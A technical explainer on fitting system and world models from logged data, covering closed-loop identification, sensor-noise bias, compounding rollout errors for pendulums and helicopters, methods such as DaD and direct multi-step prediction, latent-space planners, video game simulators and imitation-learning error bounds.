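$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are about 1.644 and 0.0061. Both are above zero, so the true parameters are now the only minimum. The small eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which $a$ and $b$ rise together and $a - 0.8b$ hardly changes.

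The table shows gradient descent from zero with a step size of 1/1.644, on a log long enough for averages to be exact. The last column is the factor by which the model multiplies a deviation under the backwards controller.

| Steps | Mean squared error | $a$ | $b$ | Factor under $u = +0.4s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7530 | 0.304 | −0.240 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.7501 | 0.487 | −0.013 | 0.48 |
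| 200 | 0.7488 | 0.615 | 0.146 | 0.67 |
| 600 | 0.7476 | 0.835 | 0.420 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.7475 | 0.885 | 0.482 | 1.08 |
| True system | 0.7475 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.10 |

The first step removes about 98% of the excess loss but leaves about 92% of the distance to the true parameters. That distance then halves about every 187 steps. The model's estimate of the heater's effect has the wrong sign until step 107, and the model does not predict growth under the backwards controller until step 592. Between step 1 and step 592, the mean squared error falls by less than 1%.

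Someone watching the loss would probably stop training long before then. On a test log of 1,000 rows with normally distributed disturbances, chance shifts the measured error by about 0.03, which is six times the improvement remaining after the first step. A converged loss is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct in directions where the data barely vary. Rollouts can depend heavily on those directions, and in simulated walking robots they can keep fluctuating after the loss has settled.

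Grosse's notes recommend normalising the inputs, which means rescaling each to an average of zero and a variance of one. That often speeds up descent, but here it only reduces the ratio of the eigenvalues from about 270 to 258. The ratio stays high because $s$ and $u$ move together, and rescaling them separately doesn't change that. Solving the two linear equations directly would avoid the slow descent.

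### How many records the fit needs

An exact solution still depends on the particular disturbances in the log. Bach shows that for a linear model with $d$ parameters, $n$ rows and disturbance variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess in mean squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} .$$

For the room with 1,000 rows, this is 0.0015, or 0.2% of the minimum error. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality for linear rules* (2025) credits Tsybakov (2003) with a lower bound of the same size, which Mourtada refined in 2022. In general, therefore, no other method does much better.

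The parameters can be much less certain than this small excess suggests. Their covariance is $(\sigma^2/n)\,C^{-1}$, so the variance along direction $j$ is $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_j)$. The loss multiplies this variance by $\lambda_j$, so every direction adds the same $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected loss, however poorly the log determines it. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.02 along the well-covered direction and 0.35 along the poorly covered one. For $b$ alone it is 0.27, more than half the true value, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 30,000 rows.

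Bach's calculation treats the inputs as fixed, whereas in this log each disturbance affects later inputs. But Somalwar and colleagues obtain the same covariance for long logs of linear systems. More exploration can replace some of the data, because the variance of the estimate of $b$ is $\sigma^2$ divided by the product of $n$ and the variance of the exploratory noise. With ten times the exploratory variance, a tenth as many rows give the same precision.

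### Learning from a system under control

Control engineers call a system with its controller running a *closed loop*. Most logs of real equipment come from closed loops. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives the examples of production plants, heating systems and water supply, where switching off the controller for an experiment would cost too much.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, work through almost the same case as the room, a first-order system whose controller multiplies the output by a constant gain. They find a whole line of equally good parameter pairs and point out that knowing the gain doesn't help. For the room, knowing that the gain is −0.8 gives only the equation $a - 0.8b = 0.5$. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) reports that identifying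 models of electrical loads is likewise not feasible with constant feedback and no outside disturbance to the loop.

Logs from two controllers solve the problem. Suppose the room also runs for a while under $u = -0.2s$, when its deviation shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step. The two logs give

$$a - 0.8\,b = 0.5, \qquad a - 0.2\,b = 0.8 .$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.6b = 0.3$, so $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$. With half the rows from each controller and no exploratory noise, gradient descent halves the remaining parameter error about every 12 steps instead of every 187. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that two suitably chosen linear controllers are enough for any linear system with as many inputs as outputs.

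The gains have to differ substantially. With gains of −0.8 and −0.79, the two shrinkage factors are 0.500 and 0.505, and an error of 0.005 in either factor changes the estimate of $b$ by 0.5. Measuring one factor that precisely takes about 30,000 rows.

A controller that reacts one step late can also help. If it applies $u_t = -0.8 s_{t-1}$, its action is no longer a fixed multiple of the current state. Fitting the next state to the current and previous states gives coefficients of 0.9 and −0.4, and dividing the second by the known gain of −0.8 gives $b = 0.5$.

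Otherwise, the experimenter can add a signal from outside, as the random 0.1 kW changes did. The usual requirement is *persistent excitation*. A signal $d$ is persistently exciting of order $n$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ D_t D_t^\top \right] \succ 0, \qquad D_t = (d_{t-1}, d_{t-2}, \ldots, d_{t-n})^\top .$$

Here $\succ 0$ means that all eigenvalues of the matrix are positive, or equivalently that no fixed weighted sum of $n$ successive values is always zero. A constant signal has order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A single sine wave has order 2, and independent random changes satisfy the condition for every $n$. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems with Output Perturbation Limits* (2025) proves that a bounded signal of high enough order makes a closed-loop log sufficient to identify a common class of linear models.

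Changes to the target temperature can also make it possible to recover both $a$ and $b$. If the target is $r_t$, the controller applies $u_t = -0.8(s_t - r_t)$ and the room follows $s_{t+1} = 0.5 s_t + 0.4 r_t + e_t$. An engineer who fits these two coefficients and knows the gain can calculate $b = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. This is the *indirect* approach. The *direct* approach, which behavioural cloning uses, fits the recorded $s$ and $u$ and ignores the controller.

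Feedback can even improve the data. Gustavsson and colleagues compare experiments under the same limit on output variance, and find that the best input for a first-order system usually includes feedback. Their rule of thumb is to steady the output as much as possible, then add random noise until the output variance reaches the limit. For the room, a gain of −1.8 cancels the current deviation, so the engineer can add exploratory noise of variance 1 while the variance of $s$ stays at 1. About 300 rows then determine $b$ as precisely as 30,000 did before, although the heater's power has to swing two and a half times as widely. The engineer also needs to know $a$ and $b$ roughly in advance to choose the gain.

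In the two-parameter case, a plot of $u$ against $s$ shows the problem at once, because every point lies on a straight line. But Gustavsson and colleagues show that when the order of the system is unknown, one cannot in general tell from the log whether a fitted model is the only possible one.

Such logs cause more problems for flexible models. A thermostat that switches between off and full power breaks the straight-line relation, which makes it easier to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately with a linear model. This doesn't help with a neural network if the power depends only on the current temperature, because the network can still fit the log without using the heater input. In the same way, ENVI's network could fit its data without using the steering input when it was trained on a single controller.

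Even an informative log can produce a wrong model if the disturbances persist. A cold spell is one example, if the log leaves out the outdoor temperature. The heater's power then helps predict the next disturbance, and the fit may attribute the effect of that disturbance to the heater. Enqvist demonstrates this in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* with 10,000 samples from a simulated closed loop. A model of the right order gave a biased answer when it left out the persistence of the disturbances, while one that included it was accurate.

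Enqvist's general result is that the direct approach converges to the true system if the data are informative and the model can describe both the system and its disturbances, which is reassuring for one-step fitting. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) brings the direct, indirect and related approaches into one prediction-error framework.

### Noise in the sensor

Errors in the measurements cause a bias that remains even without a controller. Leave the heater at its usual power, so that $s_{t+1} = 0.9 s_t + e_t$, and suppose the thermometer reads $y_t = s_t + v_t$. The sensor noise $v_t$ is independent from one reading to the next, with a quarter of the variance of $s$. A one-step fit of each reading to the previous one tends to the covariance of successive readings divided by the variance of a single reading:

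$$\hat{a} \to \frac{0.9\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + 0.25\,\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \frac{0.9}{1.25} = 0.72 .$$

The noise increases the denominator but not the numerator, because errors in different readings are unrelated. A longer log only brings the estimate closer to 0.72.

The right coefficient for predicting one step from a single reading is 0.72. A fifth of the variance in the readings is noise, so the best guess of the true deviation is 0.8 times the reading, and 90% of that remains at the next step. A rollout goes wrong because it applies the factor of 0.8 again at every step, even though its own predictions contain no fresh sensor noise. After ten steps, it predicts $0.72^{10}$, about 4% of the original reading, while the best prediction is $0.8 \times 0.9^{10}$, about 28%.

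The bias can also go the other way. Somalwar and colleagues give an example in which a noisy sensor measures only one of two state variables. Both eigenvalues of the true system are 0.9, but the one-step fit tends to 0.99, so its rollouts decay far too slowly. With such incomplete measurements, their ranking of methods reverses, and training on rollouts gives a bias no larger than the one-step fit's and often smaller.

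For the room, an older reading is enough to correct the estimate. The covariance is $0.9\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$ between readings one step apart and $0.81\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$ between readings two steps apart. Sensor noise affects neither covariance, so dividing the second by the first gives the corrected estimate, 0.9.

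## Pendulum and helicopter models: errors that grow when predictions are fed back

When two models have the same one-step loss, their usefulness as simulators depends on how strongly each one shrinks or amplifies existing errors at each step. A model of a heated room can be useful because errors fade during a rollout, but a model of a pendulum balanced upright can be useless because they grow.

### How fast the error can grow

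Suppose the model and the real system start from the same state and receive the same actions. After the next step, the difference between them has two parts:

$$\hat{s}_{k+1} - s_{k+1} = \big[f(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\big] + \big[f(s_k, a_k) - s_{k+1}\big] .$$

The first bracket is the old error after the model has passed it on, and the second is the new one-step error. Suppose the new error is never larger than $e$, and the model never stretches the difference between two states by more than a factor $L$ (its *Lipschitz constant*). If $d_k$ is the size of the error after $k$ steps, then

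$$d_{k+1} \le L\,d_k + e, \qquad d_0 = 0 .$$

The error is at most $e$ after one step, $e(1 + L)$ after two and $e(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. After $K$ steps,

$$d_K \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{K-1}) .$$

The table gives this limit for $e = 0.01$.

| $L$ | Example | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Heated room | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | Angle of a turntable | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
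| 1.1 | Pendulum balanced upright | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With $L = 0.9$, the sum in brackets never reaches 10, so the error stays below 0.1 however long the rollout. With $L = 1$, the bound is the sum of the one-step errors. For a metre-long pendulum with a reading every 0.03 seconds, $L$ is about 1.1 once the fall is under way. After 50 steps, or 1.5 seconds, the bound is 11.6 radians, which is nearly two full turns, so it no longer guarantees anything about the pendulum's position.

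Making the model more accurate extends the guaranteed horizon much less when $L$ is above 1. If a user can tolerate an error of 0.5, cutting $e$ from 0.01 to 0.001 extends the horizon from 50 steps to 500 when $L = 1$, but only from 18 to 41 when $L = 1.1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of the bound, proportional to $eL^K/(L-1)$, and credits it to Asadi and others (2018).

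This limit is a worst case, reached only if every new error is as large as possible and points in the direction that later steps stretch most. If the errors are independent, with an average of zero and a typical size of 0.01, the typical error after 50 steps is 0.07 for $L = 1$ and 2.6 for $L = 1.1$. Real models usually fall between the worst case and the independent case because many of their mistakes repeat, as when a model underestimates gravity at every step.

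The bound also depends on how the model behaves outside the log. In the derivation above, $L$ has to hold for the model everywhere between the true and the predicted states. If we split the error the other way, $L$ describes the real system, but $e$ has to hold at every state the rollout reaches. A low one-step loss guarantees neither condition, because it is an average over recorded states. A pendulum model fitted to small swings may have an error of 0.01 on those swings and a much larger one near the top.

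If a controller responds to the state, it takes different actions in the simulation and in reality, so $L$ must account for both the model and the controller. If the controller pushes the upright pendulum back by 0.3 of its deviation at each step, the combined factor is $1.1 - 0.3 = 0.8$, and the error stays below 0.05 over any horizon. Such feedback may also have steadied ENVI's long runs. It doesn't help if the model is wrong about the effect of the actions, as the room model was with the backwards controller.

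### Collecting data where the new controller goes

The most direct remedy is to collect data where the model will have to make predictions. Control engineers had long done this informally. They fitted a model, used it to design a controller, tried the controller on the real system and collected more data if the controller performed badly. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee.

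They first analysed the simpler "batch" method, which collects one set of data, fits a model and computes the best controller for that model. This controller tends to rely on the model's errors, which are likely to be largest where data is sparse. When no model in the chosen class is exactly right, more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining error may be tiny on the collected data but large in the states the new controller reaches.

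Spreading the data evenly over all states and actions protects against this, but the guarantee weakens as the number of states and actions grows. The experimenter must also usually be able to put the system into any state, which is hard with a helicopter.

Ross and Bagnell's loop starts from a rough model and computes a controller for it. In each round, half of the new transitions come from running the current controller on the real system, and the other half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's flights. The algorithm adds both halves to all the earlier data, refits the model and computes the next controller. The even split matters because a model with limited flexibility can't fit all the data accurately. If exploration supplied only a small share of the data, the model could fit that share poorly, and the loop could settle on a mediocre controller.

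The guarantee holds even if the real system is not in the class of models. If the loop does not find a good controller, then no model in the class has a low error on the collected data, and the engineer needs a better class. The batch method can fail without this warning, because its model may fit the training data well and still produce a bad controller.

They tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In the hovering task, random forces disturbed the helicopter. In one version, the controls also acted one step late, so no model that used only the current state could be exact. Each method collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it.

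The researchers tried three sources of exploration: small random changes around the desired flight path, flights by an expert controller, and the same flights with noise added to the controls. The loop reached good performance with all three, while the batch method did so with only one in each version of the task.

The loop eventually also beat the expert. The expert controller used a linear approximation of the simulator's true equations that is accurate near a perfect hover. Noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from hover, and the loop learned the linear model that worked best in the states the helicopter visited. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which used the expert's data only in the first round, improved at first, then levelled off for lack of exploration.

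The second task was a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles an axis with its nose pointing inwards. The controller from the initial model could not perform the manoeuvre at all. With every source of exploration, the loop again outperformed the batch method, using 500 transitions per round over 100 rounds.

The guarantee holds only if the planner finds a nearly optimal controller for each model. Talvitie points out in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* that this is rarely possible in complex problems. The loop also has to run its early controllers on the real system, and some of them will be bad.

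### Training on the model's own predictions

Some states in a rollout are dangerous to visit, such as a helicopter flying upside down, and others are physically impossible. A weight on a one-metre string stays on a circle, but a model that predicts its coordinates may put it 1.05 metres from the pivot, and no experiment can show what would happen next from there.

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, therefore took the corrections from the existing log. They treated the model as if it were a copied controller whose "action" is the next state, and the log as the expert that shows what it should have done. Their method, Data as Demonstrator (DaD), works as follows:

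1. Make the usual training pairs from the log, each recorded state with the recorded state that followed it, and fit a model.
2. Start the model from the first state of each recorded trajectory and run it for the length of that trajectory.
3. Pair each predicted state with the recorded state one step later. The model's prediction for step 5, for example, becomes an input whose target is the recorded state at step 6.
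4. Add these pairs to the existing ones and fit the model again.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model. After a set number of rounds, keep the model with the lowest rollout error on separate validation trajectories.

Each fit is still ordinary supervised learning, so the method keeps the advantages of a one-step loss. It also works with models that have no gradient, such as random forests. Talvitie had proposed a similar idea, called "hallucinated replay", in 2014, but without a guarantee.

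The last step is necessary because rollout error doesn't fall in every round. The one-step loss on the growing data set usually rises at first, because the new pairs are harder to fit, and levels off as the rollouts stop changing. Judging the method by this loss alone would therefore suggest that it makes the model worse.

The first tests used 1,000 simulated trajectories, each 30 steps long, of a freely moving pendulum and cart-pole (a cart with a pole hinged to it). The third system was the simulated helicopter, with a controller meant to keep it hovering. The researchers held back a tenth of the trajectories for testing and divided the rollout error by the size of the signal.

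| System | Type of model | Error, one-step training | Error with DaD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Kernel regression | 6.0 | 3.3 | 45% |
| Cart-pole | Kernel regression | 19.7 | 8.5 | 57% |
| Helicopter | Kernel regression | 44.2 | 25.3 | 43% |
| Cart-pole | Random forest | 18.2 | 11.9 | 35% |
| Helicopter | Random forest | 33.9 | 33.8 | 0.3% |

The benefit of DaD depended heavily on the type of model. On the helicopter, the random forest had a lower error than kernel regression after one-step training. DaD barely improved the random forest, but it improved kernel regression enough to give it the lower error.

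The researchers also tested DaD on short videos of repetitive scenes. It reduced the error by 76% for waves on a beach with a random forest, but by only 3% for a wind farm with kernel regression. The one-step model of a fireplace failed in a different way, with its predictions fading to the average frame by the middle of the rollout. This happens when a model shrinks differences too strongly, which keeps errors small but makes the simulated fire stop moving.

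A follow-up on linear models shows how closely these results match the bound. In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a model to the recorded position of a toy slot car, on a scale from 0 to 1 around the track. The model's largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to $L$, was 1.0122, enough to multiply an error by 38 over 300 steps. DaD reduced the eigenvalue to 0.9986. The rollout error after 50 steps hardly changed (0.0125 without DaD and 0.0120 with it), but after 300 steps it fell from 0.541 to 0.029. On a second recording, the ordinary model was already stable, and DaD made little difference and was worse at some horizons.

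Step 3 is the method's weakness because the recorded next state may not be the true response to the predicted state. For example, suppose an upright pendulum's lean grows by a factor of 1.1 per step (ignoring its speed), and the log has a lean of 0.10 radians followed by one of 0.11. If the model's rollout has reached 0.12 instead of 0.10, DaD adds the pair $0.12 \to 0.11$, although a real pendulum leaning by 0.12 would go to 0.132.

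The target is wrong by 0.022, the rollout's error of 0.02 multiplied by $L$. Targets are therefore least accurate for unstable systems and late in long rollouts, where correction is needed most. One precaution is to discard pairs in which the prediction differs too much from the record.

Such pairs teach the model to return to the recorded trajectory, which is useful for forecasting. But a model meant for testing controllers has to predict correctly what the pendulum does when it is off that trajectory, and one trained on many of these pairs could make the pendulum look easier to balance than it is. This problem disappears if the system has no disturbances and the model already matches it, because the model's predictions then coincide with the log. It also doesn't arise for impossible states, such as the weight being 1.05 metres from its pivot, because they have no true response for the pairs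 to contradict.

With enough rounds and unlimited new trajectories, DaD is guaranteed to find a model that does about as well on its own rollouts as the best single model could do on all the added pairs. For linear models and kernel regression, the total error then grows in proportion to the horizon rather than exponentially. But if the new pairs contradict the old ones, even the best model has a large error on them, so the guarantee still allows large rollout errors.

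The models in the 2015 experiments did not take actions as inputs. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended DaD to models that do, and used them to design controllers for simulated systems and physical robots.

### One step at a time or several at once

Another way to stop errors from feeding back is to predict the distant state directly. A *direct multi-step model* takes the current state and a sequence of planned actions, and predicts the state at the end of the sequence. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, found that this led to better choices of action than applying a one-step model repeatedly.

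However, the direct model has more parameters to learn. In the version that Somalwar and colleagues analyse, each step of the horizon has its own set, so the total grows with the horizon. They compare this model with an ordinary one-step fit and a one-step model trained on rollouts, partly building on results they published in 2025. When the system is stable and fully measured, the ordinary one-step fit is the most accurate, followed by the one-step model trained on rollouts and then the direct model.

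The difference in error between the direct model and the one-step rollout depends on how quickly deviations in the system's state shrink. For a system with one state variable and no actions, their formulas give the extra error caused by having a finite log. When predicting five steps ahead, the direct model's extra error is a third larger than the one-step rollout's if a deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step, and 23 times as large if it halves at each step. The one-step rollout has less extra error because it estimates the shrinkage factor well and raises it to the fifth power, while the direct model estimates the much smaller result from noisy data. As the factor approaches 1, the difference disappears.

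This order reverses when measurements are incomplete, and the direct model has the lowest error of the three once the log is long enough. For the room's noisy thermometer, fitting each reading directly to the one ten steps earlier gives the correct figure of 28%, while the one-step rollout gave 4%. The rollout's figure is too low because it applies the discount for sensor noise at every step instead of once.

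These differences can determine whether a controller works. Somalwar and colleagues used each model to plan 20 steps ahead for a system with two state variables, where a noisy sensor measured only one of them. In the easier version, with eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.75, the one-step model gave a stable controller only when the log was long enough. With both eigenvalues at 0.75, only the direct model gave a stable controller.

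But more accurate predictions did not always lead to better control. In a test with a fully measured state, the direct model predicted less accurately than the one-step model trained on rollouts, but its controller approached optimal performance faster as the log grew.

The proofs exclude unstable systems such as the upright pendulum. The researchers found the same two rankings in simulations of a small nonlinear system with 300 records, but have no proof for that case. Their models use only the latest measurement. A one-step model that uses a window of recent readings, like ENVI's, already recovers part of what the sensor doesn't measure, so it would probably benefit less from direct prediction.

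### Planning from camera images

Similar questions arise for robots that plan from camera images. A network first turns each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the system model predicts how an action will change that list. A planner then tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one predicted to end closest to the goal.

In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a model of this kind, called SALT, to control how errors spread. For a given action, SALT predicts the next state by multiplying the current state by a fixed matrix and adding a constant. How an error grows or shrinks therefore depends only on the actions, not on the states the rollout has reached. The researchers trained SALT on five-step rollouts, scoring every predicted state against the recorded one.

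They compared SALT with LeWorldModel, a more flexible network that normally trains on one-step predictions, in four simulated tasks. SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times as large as LeWorldModel's, but its average success rate was higher, at 92.7% compared with 82.7%. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, SALT's rollout error was larger than LeWorldModel's for the first four steps and smaller after that. Over 20 steps, SALT's error grew by a factor of 6.3 and LeWorldModel's by a factor of 12.8.

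SALT's structure and its training on rollouts both contributed. The table gives average success rates in per cent for each combination.

| Training | LeWorldModel | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 82.7 | 84.4 |
| Five-step rollouts | 77.8 | 92.7 |

Training on rollouts raised SALT's score by 8.3 points and lowered LeWorldModel's by 4.9, so it can't be expected to help every model. SALT's advantage was 26.7 points on the task of moving a cube with a robot arm, but less than one point on the task of pushing the block, which is well within the variation between test runs. The researchers trained one model of each kind per task for this comparison, so luck in training may account for some of the differences.

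The cube task also gave evidence that planners were exploiting model errors. In 23.3% of LeWorldModel's attempts, a plan looked good in the model but far worse after the robot carried it out and the model received a new image. With SALT, this happened in 2.0% of attempts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, had better results from training LeWorldModel on its own rollouts. Its success rate on a task that involves getting past a wall rose from 52.8% to 83.6%. But they also trained it to judge whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close together in latent space, and accurate prediction does not correct that. The reachability training, or the different task, may explain why their result differs from Zhang and colleagues'.

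A planner can also use fewer, longer steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner with two models, one that predicts far ahead in large steps and one that fills in the detailed movements. In the block-pushing task, a planner with only the detailed model succeeded in 84% of attempts when the goal was 25 steps away, 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75. With both models, it succeeded in 89%, 78% and 61%. The improvement comes partly from less compounding error and partly from an easier search, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps planned.

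### Video simulators

A model that simulates a video game predicts each frame from earlier frames and the player's key presses. It has to use its own predicted frames as input for as long as somebody plays, so small flaws in the picture can quickly accumulate.

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known example, GameNGen, a neural network that simulates the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. The researchers trained a program to play the game, recorded its play as it improved from beginner to expert, and trained GameNGen to predict the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions. With ordinary training, the picture deteriorated after 20 to 30 frames, or little more than a second of play, even when the player stood still.

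To counter this, they added random noise to the past frames during training but kept the true next frame as the target, so the network learned to produce a clean frame from flawed ones. Noise in the inputs would normally bias the fit, as it did with the thermometer. But GameNGen's network also receives the noise level as an input, so it can learn to respond differently to clean and noisy frames.

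This takes less computation than DaD because training needs no rollouts, and the target stays close to the correct response because the noise usually leaves the scene recognisable. But random noise only roughly imitates the errors that a model makes. It does not produce a door that has gradually changed shape or an enemy that has vanished. In GameNGen the method worked well enough that people shown clips of up to about three seconds could tell the real game from the simulation only slightly more often than chance.

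*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on its actual errors. The model generates a whole short video, building each part on the frames it has already produced. The training program then compares the generated videos as a group with the kind of videos the model should produce. One version makes this comparison with a discriminator, so it is a form of adversarial imitation.

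The comparison is between groups of videos, so no generated frame has to match a particular recorded one, which avoids DaD's false targets. A generated video can drift away from every recording as long as it still looks real. However, this is a weaker test of cause and effect, because a realistic video can still show the wrong response to an action.

The original Self Forcing model generates videos from a text description and does not take actions as input, so it is not a full system model. *Matrix-Game 2.0* (2025) applies the same training method to a simulator that responds to keyboard and mouse input at 25 frames per second.

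Training rollouts also have to be long enough. Self Forcing trained on videos of about five seconds, and picture quality still declined when it generated much longer ones. *Self-Forcing++* (2025) runs the model well past that length during training, takes short segments from the result and corrects them with a stronger video model. Its longest videos last four minutes and 15 seconds.

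## Simulated walking robots: how error depends on the horizon

The bound in the previous section depends on $L$, the most that one step can amplify an existing error. For a walking robot, $L$ is large and hard to estimate, because a foot that lands slightly late can make the robot fall. Another branch of the theory avoids $L$ by measuring error as lost *reward*, the points a robot earns at each step for doing its task. The robot can earn only a limited number of points per step, so even a fall loses a limited number per step. The total reward lost depends on how likely a serious mistake is and how many steps remain when it happens.

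### A fall with no recovery

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned controller's loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the copy chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, then

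$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon .$$

In this example, a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright. The expert never falls. The copy takes a wrong action once in 1,000 steps on average, and after any wrong action the robot falls and cannot get up. The table compares the copy's expected loss of points with what it would be if the robot got up immediately and lost only one point per wrong action.

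| Steps | Points lost, no recovery | Points lost, immediate recovery | Bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the loss without recovery, because the robot has twice as many chances to fall and loses twice as many points in a typical fall. By 1,000 steps, 63% of the robots have fallen and the loss grows more slowly.

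A system model can lose its place in a similar way. Suppose a lamp switches between on and off at every step, and a model predicts its next state from the current one with an error rate of 0.001. In a rollout, one wrong prediction leaves the model out of step with the lamp until a second one happens to bring it back. The expected number of wrong states is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2} ,$$

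which is 4.7 in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If the model received the true state at every step, it would make 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and one in 1,000. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit the formula to a 2006 example by Kääriäinen.

They also give a smaller bound for tasks in which the expert can recover. If one wrong action costs at most $u$ extra when the expert takes over afterwards, the copy's extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the copy itself reaches, which ordinary cloning does not control. Their method, DAgger, runs the copy, asks the expert for the right action in each state it reached and adds the answers to the training data. Ross and Bagnell's loop for helicopter models applies the same idea to a system model.

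The quadratic bound describes the worst case, and cloning often does better. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), point out that Ross and Bagnell's example used a controller designed to make mistakes at a chosen rate. Cloning itself makes no mistakes on that example after a single recording. They therefore built a harder case, in which the robot keeps reaching rare states that no recording contains. With $|S|$ states and $N$ recordings, no method can guarantee a loss much below $|S|T^2/N$, even if it can ask the expert what to do during practice runs. Cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic.

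### Two bounds for a learned system

Xu and colleagues do this kind of analysis for system models. They compare the total reward a controller would earn in the real system, $V_{\text{real}}$, with the total it earns in the model, $V_{\text{model}}$. A reward $k$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

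Their Lemma 3 covers cloned models. If no step earns or loses more than $R$, then

$$\left|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{model}}\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi} .$$

The first term comes from the model's errors and the second from a change of controller. Both $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_\pi$ are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $\epsilon_m$ is the average divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, over the states and actions in the log. It equals the amount by which the one-step negative log-likelihood exceeds its minimum. $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest divergence, in any state, between the action distributions of the controller under test and the controller that produced the log.

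Theorem 3 covers models trained adversarially:

$$\left|V_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{model}}\right| \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi} .$$

The model-error term now grows in proportion to the effective horizon instead of its square. But $\epsilon_m$ is defined differently here, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between transitions (state, action and next state) from the model's rollouts and those from the real system, both under the controller that produced the log.

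With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.0001$, the model-error term is about $140R$ for the cloned model and $2.8R$ for the adversarial one. Each of the two totals lies between $-100R$ and $100R$, so they can differ by at most $200R$. The cloning bound therefore guarantees very little, even for an error this small.

Three steps lead to the figure of 140:

1. A KL divergence of 0.0001 means that, for one step, the model and the system differ by at most about 0.7 percentage points in the probability of any outcome.
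2. In a rollout, these differences can add up over the effective horizon. The states the model visits can then differ from the real ones by up to 99 × 0.7, or about 70 percentage points.
3. The total rewards can differ by that share of $200R$, which is $140R$.

The adversarial bound skips the second step because its error, $\epsilon_m$, is measured between whole rollouts and reality, so it already includes any error that builds up along the rollout. An $\epsilon_m$ of 0.0001 limits the difference in visited transitions to 1.4 percentage points, and 1.4% of $200R$ is $2.8R$.

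The two figures therefore do not mean that adversarial training is 50 times as accurate. A cloned model with a one-step error of 0.0001 may have a far larger error by the adversarial measure, and an adversarial model may need much more training to reach 0.0001 on its rollouts, or may never reach it. The theorem applies to a model that already has the low error and does not show how to train one.

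The second term is the same in both bounds and still grows with the square of the effective horizon. If $\epsilon_\pi$ is also 0.0001, this term is $283R$, more than the largest possible gap. If the new controller ever takes an action that the old one would never take, $\epsilon_\pi$ is infinite. Adversarial training therefore does not reduce the main difficulty of testing a new controller.

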